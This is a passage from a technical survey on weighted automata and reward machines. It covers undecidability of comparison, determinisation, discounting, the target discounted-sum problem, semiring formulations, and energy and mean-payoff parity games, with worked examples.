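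The difficulty of checking inclusion depends on whether B is deterministic. If it is, A exceeds B on some trace exactly when a single run of A does, so the algorithm can look for that run. If B can have several runs on the same trace, the algorithm must find a trace on which A exceeds all of them.

### Catching an error in a computation

Daniel Krob proved the basic undecidability result in the 1990s. He showed that no algorithm can decide whether every trace of a min-plus automaton with integer weights has a value below a given threshold. A min-plus automaton reads finite traces, and the value of a trace is the smallest total weight of any of its runs. (Reversing the signs of all weights turns the smallest total back into the largest, or best.) Krob's proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is about whole-number solutions of equations. *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, by Almagor,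 Boker and Kupferman, gives a more direct proof that uses only automata.

The proof relies on two-counter machines. These are programs whose only memory is a pair of counters, x and y, which start at 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually halts with both counters at 0. Here is a small one that does:

1. Add 1 to x.
2. If x = 0, go to line 5. Otherwise, go to line 3.
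3. Subtract 1 from x.
4. Go to line 2.
5. Halt.

One can write its run as the trace "add, go to 3, subtract, go to 2, go to 5, halt". The proof constructs an automaton that gives cost 1 to a correct record of such a run and cost 0 or less to every other trace. The automaton's finitely many states cannot store x, which may grow without limit, but the running cost can. At the start, the automaton chooses one of five checkers:

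- The command checker follows the program line by line and ignores the counters. It charges 1 when the trace halts where the program allows it. If a command is out of place, the cost stays at 0.
- The positive-jump checker for x starts at cost 1, adds 1 for each addition to x and subtracts 1 for each subtraction, so its cost is always 1 + x. Whenever the trace jumps as if x were positive, the run may subtract 1 and freeze its cost. The frozen cost is x, which is at least 1 if the jump was right and 0 if it was wrong.
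- The zero-jump checker for x reverses these signs, so its cost is 1 − x. Whenever the trace jumps as if x were 0, the run may freeze. Its cost is then 1 if the jump was right and 0 or less if it was wrong. It also catches a trace that halts while x is above 0.
- Two more jump checkers do the same for y.

The cost of a trace is the cost of its lowest-cost run, so one checker that finds an error is enough. The table shows each checker's lowest cost for four traces. The checkers for y don't matter here.

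| Trace | Command | Positive jump | Zero jump | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add, go to 3, subtract, go to 2, go to 5, halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| add, go to 3, subtract, halt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| add, go to 5, halt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| add, go to 3, subtract, go to 2, go to 3, subtract, go to 2, go to 5, halt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The second trace halts on the wrong line, the third treats x as 0 when it is 1, and the fourth treats x as positive when it is 0. In general, the program halts with both counters at 0 exactly when some trace has value 1. An algorithm that decided whether every trace has a value less than 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. The automaton needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

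The negative weight is essential because the cost has to fall when a counter falls. If no weight is negative, a run that has reached the threshold can never drop below it, so an algorithm can stop tracking its exact cost. Universality is then PSPACE-complete.

Comparing two automata stays undecidable even without negative weights. Adding 1 to every weight of the automaton above raises the value of each trace by its length and leaves only the weights 0, 1 and 2. The original automaton gives a trace a value above 0 exactly when the new one gives it a value greater than its length. So no algorithm can decide whether an automaton with weights 0, 1 and 2 gives every trace a value no greater than its length, even though a one-state deterministic automaton can compute that length.

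Adding a reset command extends the argument to infinite traces and mean payoffs. If the program has a correct halting run, a trace can then repeat it forever with a positive average weight. Otherwise, every trace has a run of the automaton whose average weight keeps returning to 0 or below.

Searching through all finite traces will eventually find a violation of the budget if there is one, but there is no computable limit after which it is safe to stop. Specifiers can instead use simulation, a stricter test that is decidable but may reject a valid comparison. The difficulty also depends on taking the lowest or highest value over all runs. Equality is decidable for automata with rational weights that multiply the weights along each run and add up the results.

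Daviaud, Guillon and Merlet showed in 2017 that comparison is undecidable even for automata with at most 553 states. In *Two-State Max-Plus Comparison Is Decidable*, Oka (2026), with substantial help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave an algorithm that decides whether A ever exceeds B when B has at most two states. The algorithm needs to know only B's best total so far and the difference between the best totals for its two states. One counter can store that difference, because any step that uses a large difference to change the total also erases it. With three states there are two differences, and a step can use one while keeping the other. The cases from 3 to 552 states remain open.

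### Gaps between runs

If a nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, a specifier can use the equivalent for comparisons instead. Ordinary automata on finite traces always have one, but weighted automata may not.

The server in the earlier example handles client a or client b at each step. If the value of a finite trace is instead the number of steps given to the less-served client, a min-plus automaton with two states can compute it. One run counts the a's, the other counts the b's, and the lower total is the value.

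No deterministic automaton can do the same. A deterministic automaton with k states must be in the same state after i a's as after j a's, for some i < j ≤ k. The value is 0 in both cases, so if j b's follow, the automaton gives both words the same value, but the values should be i and j.

A deterministic automaton would have to store one client's lead over the other, which can be arbitrarily large. The gap of a run is the difference between its weight and the lowest weight of any run on the input read so far. A run with a large gap still matters if some continuation can give it the lowest weight. A min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is a bound B such that no run with a gap above B can later have the lowest weight. The deterministic automaton then stores gaps up to B and discards runs with larger gaps. In the server example, the gap after n a's is n, and n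 + 1 b's are always enough to give the trailing run the lowest weight, so no bound exists.

In the 1990s, Mehryar Mohri asked whether an algorithm can recognise the automata that have deterministic equivalents. For decades, researchers could answer this only for automata with restricted nondeterminism. In *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved that such an algorithm exists. It is simple to find a deterministic equivalent when there is one, by checking every deterministic automaton in turn. It is harder to recognise when this search will never succeed because the gaps grow without limit.

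The usual way to show that a quantity grows without limit is to find a stretch of the trace that increases it and repeat that stretch. This can fail for gaps, because another run may end up with a lower weight than the run whose weight is rising. In one example, blocks of one, two, three, four and five b's, each followed by an a, build up a gap of 5. The shortest extension that raises the gap to 6 is six more b's and an a. The next increase needs an even longer block, so repeating a fixed stretch cannot keep increasing the gap.

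The 2025 proof gave no limit on the running time. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026) supplied one by computing how large the gaps can become in an automaton that has a deterministic equivalent. An algorithm can then decide whether an equivalent exists by checking for a larger gap. The bound is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. Such a bound can still be extremely large, and the only known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness. *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring* (Almagor, 2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete when there is just one possible label, so that traces differ only in length.

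### Discount factors that keep gaps under control

With discounting, a large enough gap between two runs can never be overturned, because the rest of the trace has only limited weight. Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, measure the gap after n steps as the difference between the runs' discounted sums, divided by λⁿ to rescale it to the current step, where λ is the discount factor. Each further step adds the difference between the two runs' new weights to the gap and divides the result by λ. Only gaps below a fixed limit matter, so determinisation succeeds if finitely many such gaps can arise.

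If all weights and 1/λ are whole numbers, every gap is a whole number, and only finitely many gaps lie below the limit. An automaton with n states then has a deterministic equivalent with at most mⁿ states, where m is the largest difference between two weights. For n = 10 and m = 5, the bound is almost ten million states. The minimum of two such automata is another automaton of this kind, so a specifier can write conjunctions, which is not always possible with discounted-sum automata in general.

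If 1/λ is not a whole number, the gaps can be fractions with ever larger denominators. Take λ = 2/5 and an automaton with two runs. Every step of the first run has weight 0, and each step of the second has the weight written on its label, which can be 2, 0, −2, −4 or −5. On a trace that begins 2, −4, −2, 0, −2, the gap of the second run is 5, then 5/2, 5/4, 25/8 and 45/16. Later labels can be chosen in the same way so that the gaps never repeat or exceed 5. A label of −5 would close or reverse any of these gaps, so a deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each of the infinitely many gaps.

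Boker and Henzinger construct an automaton of this kind for every rational λ for which 1/λ is not a whole number. This includes every rational discount factor strictly between ½ and 1, such as 0.99. The well-behaved factors are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Even with ½, the largest of them, an event ten steps away has less than a thousandth of the weight of one now, so these factors are of little use for long tasks.

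*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) builds a single deterministic automaton that sorts traces by their discounted sums into several bands, such as "poor", "acceptable" and "good". The number of states grows only linearly with the number of bands. Such an automaton exists for every choice of rational boundaries between bands exactly when 1/λ is a whole number, the same condition as above. It can be used to compute the best policy in a decision process when the designer's utility jumps at a boundary, for example when a score reaches a pass mark.

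All of this assumes that a run can always continue. If runs can get stuck, determinisation may fail even for the well-behaved factors. Almagor and Dafni (2023), in *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable*, give an example of an automaton that reads a's, possibly followed by one final b. A run can take weight 2 on each a, or at any point take weight 3 once and weight 0 on all further a's, but then it cannot read a b. With λ = ⅓, taking weight 2 forever gives a discounted total of 3, so the second option never gives a lower total and a deterministic automaton can ignore it. With λ = ½, taking weight 2 forever gives 4, so the second option gives a lower total on long traces without a b, and the right choice depends on letters not yet read. Almagor and Dafni prove that an algorithm can decide whether such an automaton can be determinised whenever 1/λ is a whole number.

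### Hitting a target exactly

Universality and inclusion remain open for discounted sums partly because of the target discounted-sum problem. The problem is to decide, given rational numbers λ, a, b and t, with λ between 0 and 1, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve it in every case.

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) shows how the target problem arises in comparisons. An automaton can have two runs on each trace, one whose value is the discounted sum minus t and one whose value is the negative of that. The trace's value is the smaller of the two, which is negative unless the sum is exactly t. An algorithm that could decide whether every trace has a value below 0 would therefore solve the target problem. Conversely, if no sequence of an automaton's weights adds up to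 exactly the threshold, its universality problem is decidable, because after enough steps every trace is definitely above or below the threshold.

Algorithms solve the problem for finite sequences, for sequences that end in a repeating loop, and for every λ of the form 1/n. The case where λ is at least ½ is also solved, because every target between the smallest and largest possible sums is reachable. For example, with λ = 0.99 and weights 0 and 1, every t from 0 to 100 is the discounted sum of some sequence.

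That last argument fails if only certain sequences are allowed. If a 1 can appear only at every 69th position, the effective discount factor is 0.99⁶⁹, which is just below ½. An automaton can impose such a pattern, so comparison does not become easy at 0.99. The difficult sequences are those that never start repeating, and they are poorly understood. For λ = 2/5 and weights 0 and 1, nobody knows whether such a sequence can have a rational sum.

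The target problem was still open in September 2026, when Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved its stochastic version. They compute the probability that a random sequence from a given finite Markov chain hits the target exactly. The sequences that make the problem hard have total probability 0, and a finite automaton recognises the rest. The running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and in the numerical values of the weights and denominators.

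This also makes it possible to estimate, to any precision, the probability that a fixed policy scores above a threshold. When each trace is cut off after a given number of steps, some scores could still end up on either side of the threshold. As the cutoff increases, the probability of these undecided traces shrinks towards the probability of hitting the threshold exactly. Once the probability of an exact hit is known, the algorithm can determine when its estimate is precise enough.

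Choosing the policy is harder. Bertrand and colleagues compute the highest probability of hitting a target that finite-memory policies can achieve or approach. They also give an example in which every finite-memory policy hits the target with probability 0, while an infinite-memory policy is certain to hit it. No method is known for computing the best probability over all policies, because such a method would solve the original problem. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) finds the same obstacle in discounted games with several players.

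### Settling for an approximation

Specifiers rarely care about very small differences in value, so an approximation is often enough. For every discounted-sum automaton and every ε > 0, there is a deterministic automaton whose value is within ε of the original's on every trace. A simple construction stores the labels read so far until the rest of the trace is too heavily discounted to matter. Like the learning algorithm for discounted LTL, it must track far too many histories to be practical.

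Boker and Henzinger instead round the gaps to a fixed resolution. The total rounding error stays bounded because later errors count for less, just as later weights do. With λ = 0.99, an error of r at every step adds up to at most 100r. For a two-state automaton with weights between 0 and 0.01, gaps above 1 are irrecoverable, and a resolution of 0.0001 is fine enough for ε = 0.01. The resulting deterministic automaton has roughly 20,000 states. Each further state in the original automaton can multiply that number by about 10,000, and Boker and Henzinger prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable.

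To compare A with B, an algorithm can approximate both to within ε/4 and compute the largest amount by which the approximation of A exceeds that of B. If this is more than ε/2, A exceeds B on some trace. Otherwise, any excess is at most ε. The algorithm does not decide whether A ever exceeds B by more than ε. That would be as hard as deciding whether A ever exceeds B at all, because adding a constant to A's weights can raise all its values by ε.

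No such approximation exists for mean payoffs in general. For example, F G good should have value 1 on traces with finitely many faults and 0 on all others. But any deterministic automaton that gives 1 to every trace with finitely many faults also gives almost 1 to some traces whose faults never stop but are far enough apart.

### What a reward machine avoids

A reward machine is deterministic, so its designer can compare it with a revised version in polynomial time if both use mean payoffs, or if both use discounted sums with the same λ, whether that is ½ or 0.99. The construction by Alur and colleagues turns any discounted LTL formula with a single discount factor into a reward machine with the same value on every trace. A specifier can therefore compare two such formulas exactly, although the machines may be very large. LTL[F] formulas can be compared exactly without reward machines because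 each has only finitely many values.

An agent that learns from a reward machine doesn't have to compare specifications. The difficulties arise mainly when someone defines a grade as the best or worst of several running totals and then checks it against another specification. Even then, nondeterminism is harmless if all of an automaton's runs on the same trace have the same value. For discounted sums on finite traces, Boker, Henzinger and Otop show that comparison of such automata is in PSPACE.

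Determinism restricts what the designer can ask for, because each reward can depend only on what has happened so far. It also does not solve the target problem, which is to determine whether any infinite behaviour earns a discounted total of exactly t. That problem is open even for a machine with one state and two possible rewards.

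## Semirings as a common frame for reward machines

Most of the undecidability results in the last section came from taking the best or worst value among several runs. The older, algebraic theory of weighted automata allows other ways of combining runs, including adding their values, which makes some of the hard questions easy. In this theory, adding one state to a reward machine turns it into a weighted automaton.

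### One graph, three semirings

A semiring is a set of values with two associative operations, ⊕ and ⊗, whose neutral elements are 0 and 1 respectively. The operation ⊕ is also commutative, ⊗ distributes over ⊕, and 0 ⊗ x = x ⊗ 0 = 0 for every x. A weighted automaton over a semiring combines the weights along each run with ⊗, then combines the values of all accepting runs with ⊕.

As an example, an automaton starts in state 1 and can stay there on any label, with weight ½. On a good step it can instead move to state 2, with weight 1, and it then stays there for the rest of the trace with weight 1 per step. A run is accepting if it ends in state 2. The trace "good, bad, good" has two accepting runs. One moves to state 2 at the first step and has weights 1, 1, 1. The other moves at the third step and has weights ½, ½, 1.

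| Semiring | ⊕ | ⊗ | First run | Second run | Value of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean (every weight is "true") | or | and | true | true | true |
| Max-plus | maximum | + | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Real | + | × | 1 | ¼ | 1¼ |

The Boolean value is the truth value of F good, and the max-plus value is the highest total of any run. The real value is a weighted sum over the good steps, in this case the discounted sum with λ = ½ and a reward of 1 for each.

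A long trace can have exponentially many runs, but because ⊗ distributes over ⊕, an algorithm needs to store only one value per state. In *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, Kiefer (2020) writes the calculation as a product of matrices, one for each label. In the real semiring, the values for states 1 and 2 start at (1, 0) and become (½, 1), (¼, 1) and finally (⅛, 1¼).

### From a reward machine to a weighted automaton

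A reward machine emits a stream of rewards, whereas a weighted automaton returns a single value. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a simple reward machine is a Mealy machine, a deterministic automaton with an output on every transition. The following steps turn it into an automaton over the real semiring that computes the discounted sum of its rewards on any finite trace:

1. Keep the machine's states and transitions, but give every transition the weight λ.
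2. Add one extra state. Wherever the machine emits a reward r on a label, add a transition on that label from the same state to the extra state, with weight r.
3. Let the automaton stay in the extra state on any label with weight 1, and accept only there.

Each accepting run follows the machine for t steps, which gives a factor of λᵗ, and then jumps to the extra state with the current reward rₜ as the weight. Adding the weights of the runs gives r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + ⋯.

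Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 when a robot fetches coffee and 10 when the robot then reaches the office, with λ = 0.9. The robot fetches coffee, crosses a corridor and enters the office.

| After | State "no coffee" | State "has coffee" | Extra state |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| corridor | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| office | 0.729 | 0 | 9.1 |

The nonzero entry in the two middle columns shows the machine's current state and the current discount. The last column holds the discounted sum so far, which ends at 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.

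*On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar construction for probabilistic machines without discounting. That construction doubles the number of states, because the automaton must still track the probabilities of the remaining steps after collecting a reward. A deterministic machine has no such probabilities, so it needs only one extra state.

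### Equality is easy, inclusion is not

Over the rational numbers, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two weighted automata give every finite trace the same value. It subtracts one automaton from the other and checks whether the result is always 0. Each trace produces a list of values, one per state, like the rows of the table above. With n states, at most n of these lists are linearly independent. The algorithm collects traces whose lists are not linear combinations of earlier ones, and if the difference is 0 on these traces, it is 0 on all. Kiefer attributes the idea to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger and shows that if automata with n₁ and n₂ states differ, they differ on some trace of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 steps. Reward machines with two and three states become automata with three and four, so checking traces of up to six steps is enough to find any difference.

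Inclusion, which asks whether one automaton's value is ever above the other's, is undecidable for rational weights in general. It is also undecidable over min-plus, as the last section explained, and equality is no easier there. Mazowiecki, in *NP-hardness of Skolem and undecidability for min,+ weighted automata*, explains that this is because A is never above B exactly when min(A, B) equals A, and a min-plus automaton can compute that minimum. Automata over the rationals add up the values of their runs and generally cannot compute the minimum, so the argument does not carry over to them.

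For deterministic reward machines with the same discount factor λ, inclusion is decidable in polynomial time and equality is almost trivial. If two machines have the same discounted sum on every finite trace, their sums agree before and after each step, so they must emit the same reward at that step. Standard automata algorithms can check this.

The algebraic test is more useful if only finished episodes count. With λ = 0.9, a machine that gives a reward of 0.9 at the first step and one that gives a reward of 1 at the second have equal discounted sums on every trace of two or more steps, although their reward streams differ. If episodes always last at least two steps, a designer may want to treat the machines as equal. The test will treat them as equal if both automata assign 0 to unfinished traces, which requires doubling the states, as Kiefer and colleagues do.

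### Best choice or sum

Boker argues in *Quantitative vs. Weighted Automata* that researchers have used the name "weighted automata" for two different families. In what Boker calls quantitative automata, nondeterminism is a choice, so a trace gets the value of its best run. These automata use real numbers and extend naturally to games, where one player tries to raise the value and the other tries to lower it. In weighted automata proper, any commutative operation can combine the runs, and the values need not be numbers. Such an operation generally has no counterpart to represent an opponent in a game.

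The automaton built from a reward machine belongs to the second family. No one chooses among its several runs per trace, so taking the best run instead of the sum would give the wrong answer. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, define a nondeterministic reward machine that follows the first reading, in which the agent picks the machine's next state along with its own action at each step. Kazemi and colleagues allow both nondeterministic and probabilistic transitions in one machine. A single ⊕ cannot handle both, because nondeterministic transitions require the best choice and probabilistic transitions require a probability-weighted sum.

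Mean payoff fits no semiring, however one combines the runs. A semiring combines weights in pairs, and the result must not depend on how they are grouped. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 1 gives ½, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives ¼, and neither equals the true average of ⅓. On infinite traces, removing the first weight never changes the mean payoff, so every weight would have to be neutral for ⊗, but a semiring has only one neutral element for ⊗.

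Manfred Droste and Ingmar Meinecke introduced valuation monoids in 2010 to accommodate such cases. A valuation monoid keeps ⊕ but replaces ⊗ with a function that assigns a value to a whole sequence of weights. With the supremum as ⊕ and the long-run average as this function, the result is a mean-payoff automaton. Every semiring is also a valuation monoid, but valuation monoids in general lack ⊗ and its distributive law, so they do not support the step-by-step calculation or the equality test that depends on it. Much of the generality also goes unused on infinite traces, where Boker knows of few natural examples in which ⊕ is not a supremum or infimum.

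Semiring automata also have a matching logic. Monadic second-order logic can quantify over positions in a trace and over sets of positions, and it defines exactly the sets of traces that finite automata recognise. LTL is equivalent to its first-order part, which quantifies over positions only. Droste and Paul Gastin extended the correspondence to weighted automata on finite traces. In their logic, "or" and "there exists" become ⊕, while "and" and "for all" become ⊗. Over the real semiring, "there exists a good step" therefore evaluates to the number of good steps. The correspondence holds only for a restricted part of the logic. For example, two nested "for all" quantifiers can multiply a factor of 2 for every pair of positions. On a trace of length n this gives 2^(n²), which grows faster than the value of any weighted automaton over the reals.

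### Noisy rewards and formulas as guards

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes reward machines in which each transition emits a probability distribution over rewards. In the paper's main example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market with fluctuating prices. The same sequence of labels can therefore earn different rewards, so an algorithm for learning ordinary reward machines from experience may find none that fits, or may build an enormous one that fits the noise.

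Their algorithm uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine whose mean rewards lie within a noise bound of the observed rewards. In ten runs per method, it learned the mining task faster than a baseline that replayed each problematic trace 20 times and averaged the rewards, while a learner for ordinary reward machines timed out. In a farming task where the same trace rarely recurs, the baseline got stuck collecting samples, and only the new algorithm learned the optimal policy. Without noise, all three did equally well. The designer has to know the noise bound in advance, and the method may fail if the noise in one reward can hide another reward with a different mean.

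These machines fit the algebraic frame better than they might seem to. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same mean reward at every step lead to the same optimal policy, so the translation above can use the means. But a designer who cares about risk needs the whole distribution. For undiscounted whole-number rewards, Kiefer and colleagues preserve it by turning a reward of k into the weight tᵏ, where t is a variable. Multiplying weights along a run then adds up the rewards in the exponent. A trace that earns 1 or 3 with equal probability has the value ½t + ½t³, while one that always earns 2 has the value t². These polynomials differ even though both traces have the same mean reward, and a randomised algorithm can test for such differences in polynomial time.

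*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the label on each transition with a formula about the environment's state, such as 5 ≤ x < 6, so no one has to write a labelling function. The set of possible inputs may be infinite, but the finitely many formulas in a machine divide it into finitely many regions, and each region can serve as a label.

When the agent knew the machine, the symbolic version performed the same as an ordinary reward machine, as expected. Agents using either one did better than an agent without memory and, in continuous environments, better than one that saw the last 100 states. Krug and Neider also had agents learn the machine from experience. In a grid version of an office, these agents reached optimal performance and learned machines equivalent to the true one. In continuous environments, they performed well but not optimally,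 as did agents that knew the true machine. In one learned machine, the boundaries of a room one unit wide were off by up to 0.002 units. An exact equality test would reject that machine, although the error hardly matters in practice.

### What the algebra has been used for

Researchers have used the algebra to obtain results that reward machines alone do not provide, but mostly on problems other than comparing specifications. For example, Kiefer and colleagues treat the computing time of an RSA encryption program as a reward. Whether an attacker can learn something from the timing depends on whether certain automata are equivalent, which their algorithm can test.

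Other work uses the algebra for learning. Suppose a table has a row for every trace prefix, a column for every suffix, and the value of the combined trace in each cell. The rank of this table equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes those values. Spectral learning fills in part of the table from data, approximates it by a low-rank table and reads off the automaton. This needs only linear algebra, whereas the learners for stochastic and symbolic reward machines search with a constraint solver.

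Wang and Atanasov (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, applied spectral learning to three grid-world tasks, such as fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Each task had 32 successful demonstrations and 128 failed ones. With optimal demonstrations, the agent's mean scores in new environments were 0.73 to 0.80, within 0.001 of the expert's. The same method without the automaton scored 0.57 to 0.68. The automaton recognised only orders of events that appeared in its training data. In one test it missed a more efficient route because every demonstration included moving a ball out of the way before picking up the key. Wang and Atanasov did not compare the method with a reward-machine learner, and a small deterministic automaton could express all three tasks. The results therefore support the learning method more than the extra expressiveness of real weights.

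In *Efficient Planning under Partial Observability with Unnormalized Q Functions and Spectral Learning*, Li, Mazoure and colleagues (2019) study agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. Their automaton reads the agent's past actions and observations and computes a number proportional to the expected discounted reward of each possible next action. They report that in two test environments this needed less data and computing time than first learning a model of the environment and then planning with it. Unlike a reward machine, this automaton represents the reward the agent can expect rather than the designer's requirements.

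For specifications, the clearest potential gain is smaller size. Suppose each of ten events adds a reward of 1 per step from its first occurrence onward. A two-state reward machine can handle each event, but a single machine for the total must track which events have occurred, which takes 1,024 states. A weighted automaton can combine the ten small machines using one extra shared state, for a total of 21 states. The equality test could then compare two such specifications without building the large machines, though no one appears to have used it for this.

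## Energy budgets and mean-payoff parity games

A weighted automaton grades behaviour, but a controller has to produce behaviour that earns a good grade, often in an environment it cannot predict. The usual model is a game on a finite weighted graph, where each state belongs to either the controller or its environment. Whoever owns the current state picks an outgoing edge, and play continues forever. Every edge carries an integer weight, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. A strategy tells the controller which edge to pick after each history, and it wins only if it meets the objective whatever the environment does.

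In an energy game, the controller starts with some credit and must keep that credit plus the sum of the weights so far from falling below zero. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Stoelinga introduced these games in 2003 to model components with limited resources, such as power.

### The least starting credit

Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy to drive from its dock to a door. The environment decides whether the door is open. If it is, the robot delivers a parcel, recharges and returns to the dock, for a net gain of 3 units. If the door is closed, the robot first takes a detour that uses 2 units and then does the same.

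Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, in *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, compute the smallest credit that suffices from each state by updating the states' values repeatedly. An edge requires the credit needed at its target minus the edge's weight, or 0 if the result is negative. The controller chooses the edge that requires the least credit, and the environment chooses the one that requires the most.

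| State | Who moves | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | robot | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Door | environment | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Detour | robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot needs 3 units at the dock. With 2, it would run out the first time it found the door closed.

If the detour used 3 units of energy, every trip through it would lose one unit overall, and no finite credit would be enough. The estimates would rise forever, but the algorithm can stop early because a finite least credit never exceeds the sum of all the energy losses in the graph. That sum is 4 here, and the estimate for the dock reaches 5 in the fifth round, so the algorithm can stop there.

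### From credits to averages

Some finite credit is enough exactly when the controller can guarantee a mean payoff of at least 0. In both energy and mean-payoff games, a player who can win can do so with a memoryless strategy, which always picks the same edge in the same state. Once the controller has fixed such a strategy, the environment can only choose a path through the remaining graph. If it can reach a cycle with a negative total, repeating that cycle makes the average negative and uses up any credit. If it cannot, every stretch of play consists of cycles with nonnegative totals and at most n − 1 other edges, where n is the number of states. The total then never falls below −(n − 1)W, where W is the size of the largest weight. A credit of (n − 1)W is therefore enough, and the average cannot be negative.

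To require an average of at least t instead of 0, one subtracts t from every weight. If a good step has weight 1, a bad step has weight 0 and t is 0.99, the new weights are 0.01 and −0.99. The table applies this to the earlier traces.

| Trace | Long-run share of good steps | Least credit for t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad start | 1 | 9.9 |
| Fading faults | 1 | 6.71 |
| Rare faults | 0.99 | 0 |
| Growing outages | 0.99 | 0 |
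| Late collapse | 0 | no credit is enough |

The credit acts as a budget for faults. Unlike the average, it is sensitive to a bad start.

The equivalence between credits and averages holds for what a controller can guarantee, but it can fail for a single trace. Consider a trace whose faults become rarer but never stop. With t = 1, good steps add nothing to the credit and each fault subtracts 1, so the faults eventually use up any finite credit, even though the long-run share of good steps is 1.

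### Limited batteries and several resources

The growing outages need no starting credit only because the 99k good steps before each outage add exactly as much energy as its k bad steps use. A battery that holds at most 10 units and loses any surplus would run out during the eleventh outage. A limited capacity can therefore rule out long outages, which a requirement on the average cannot do.

Bouyer and colleagues compare this kind of battery with a stricter one, where exceeding the capacity counts as a failure.

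| Limits on the total | Controller alone | Game against an environment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| At least 0, surplus lost | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Between 0 and a maximum | NP-hard, in PSPACE | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem in NP ∩ coNP has a short proof for either answer. For these games, the proof is the winner's memoryless strategy. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for solving them.

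Under the strict limit, the exact level matters. Suppose a tank holds 9 litres and starts empty. The controller may add 3 litres, then 5, then 6, skipping any of these, and must then draw off 9. It succeeds only if the amounts it adds total exactly 9, and finding such amounts in a long list is a well-known hard problem. A higher starting level can make the controller fail, because the tank may overflow.

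With several resources, every edge carries a list of weights, and no resource may fall below zero. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves that deciding whether some starting credit is enough is coNP-complete. The controller may need memory, but only a finite amount, and the environment needs none. There may also be no single least credit. In one of the paper's examples with two resources, (2, 1) and (3, 0) are both enough, but (2, 0) is not. With (2, 0), the controller can survive an environment that always goes left and one that always goes right. But an environment that goes right once forces the controller to exchange a unit of the first resource for a unit of the second, leaving (1, 1), which is not enough to survive going left.

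If the number of resources is fixed, an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the numerical values of the weights, according to *Energy mean-payoff games* (2019).

When a controller must guarantee several averages at once, it can achieve more with infinite memory than with finite memory, so the energy and mean-payoff problems are equivalent only for finite-memory strategies. Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) show in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* that, with infinite memory, deciding whether the controller can guarantee the averages is coNP-complete for lower mean payoffs and in NP ∩ coNP for upper ones.

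### Requirements about what recurs forever

If the robot can also wait at its dock without using energy, the least credit there drops to 0, because it never has to leave. The designer therefore has to add a requirement that it keep making deliveries.

A parity objective can express such requirements. It gives each state a priority (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a play satisfies it if the lowest priority that recurs forever is even. A few examples:

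- For G F delivery, delivery states have priority 0 and all others have priority 1.
- For F G good, bad states have priority 1 and good states have priority 2.
- For "if requests recur forever, so do grants", grants have priority 0, requests have priority 1 and all other states have priority 2.

For more complex LTL formulas, one combines the graph with a deterministic automaton whose states carry the priorities.

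*Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2005) combines a parity objective with a mean payoff. A play that satisfies the parity objective has its mean payoff as its value, and any other play has value minus infinity. A large enough gain elsewhere could make a violation worthwhile if the penalty were finite, but no payoff can offset an infinite one.

### Visits that become ever rarer

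Suppose a machine earns 1 for each step it runs. The parity objective requires infinitely many inspections, each of which takes two steps that earn 0. The controller owns every state, so there is no opponent. Never inspecting the machine has value minus infinity, and inspecting it after every n running steps earns an average of n/(n + 2) per step.

| Loops between inspections | Mean payoff |
|---|---|
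| 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 |
| 98 | 0.98 |
| 998 | 0.998 |

No fixed n achieves a mean payoff of 1, but a strategy that keeps lengthening the wait between inspections does. If it runs one loop before the first inspection, two before the second and so on, its average after i inspections is (i + 1)/(i + 5), which tends to 1. It makes 1,411 inspections in the first million steps and never stops inspecting, but the gaps between inspections grow without bound.

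Finite memory cannot achieve this, as in the maintenance example in the section on frequencies. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example and prove that optimal strategies always exist in these games, though they may need infinite memory.

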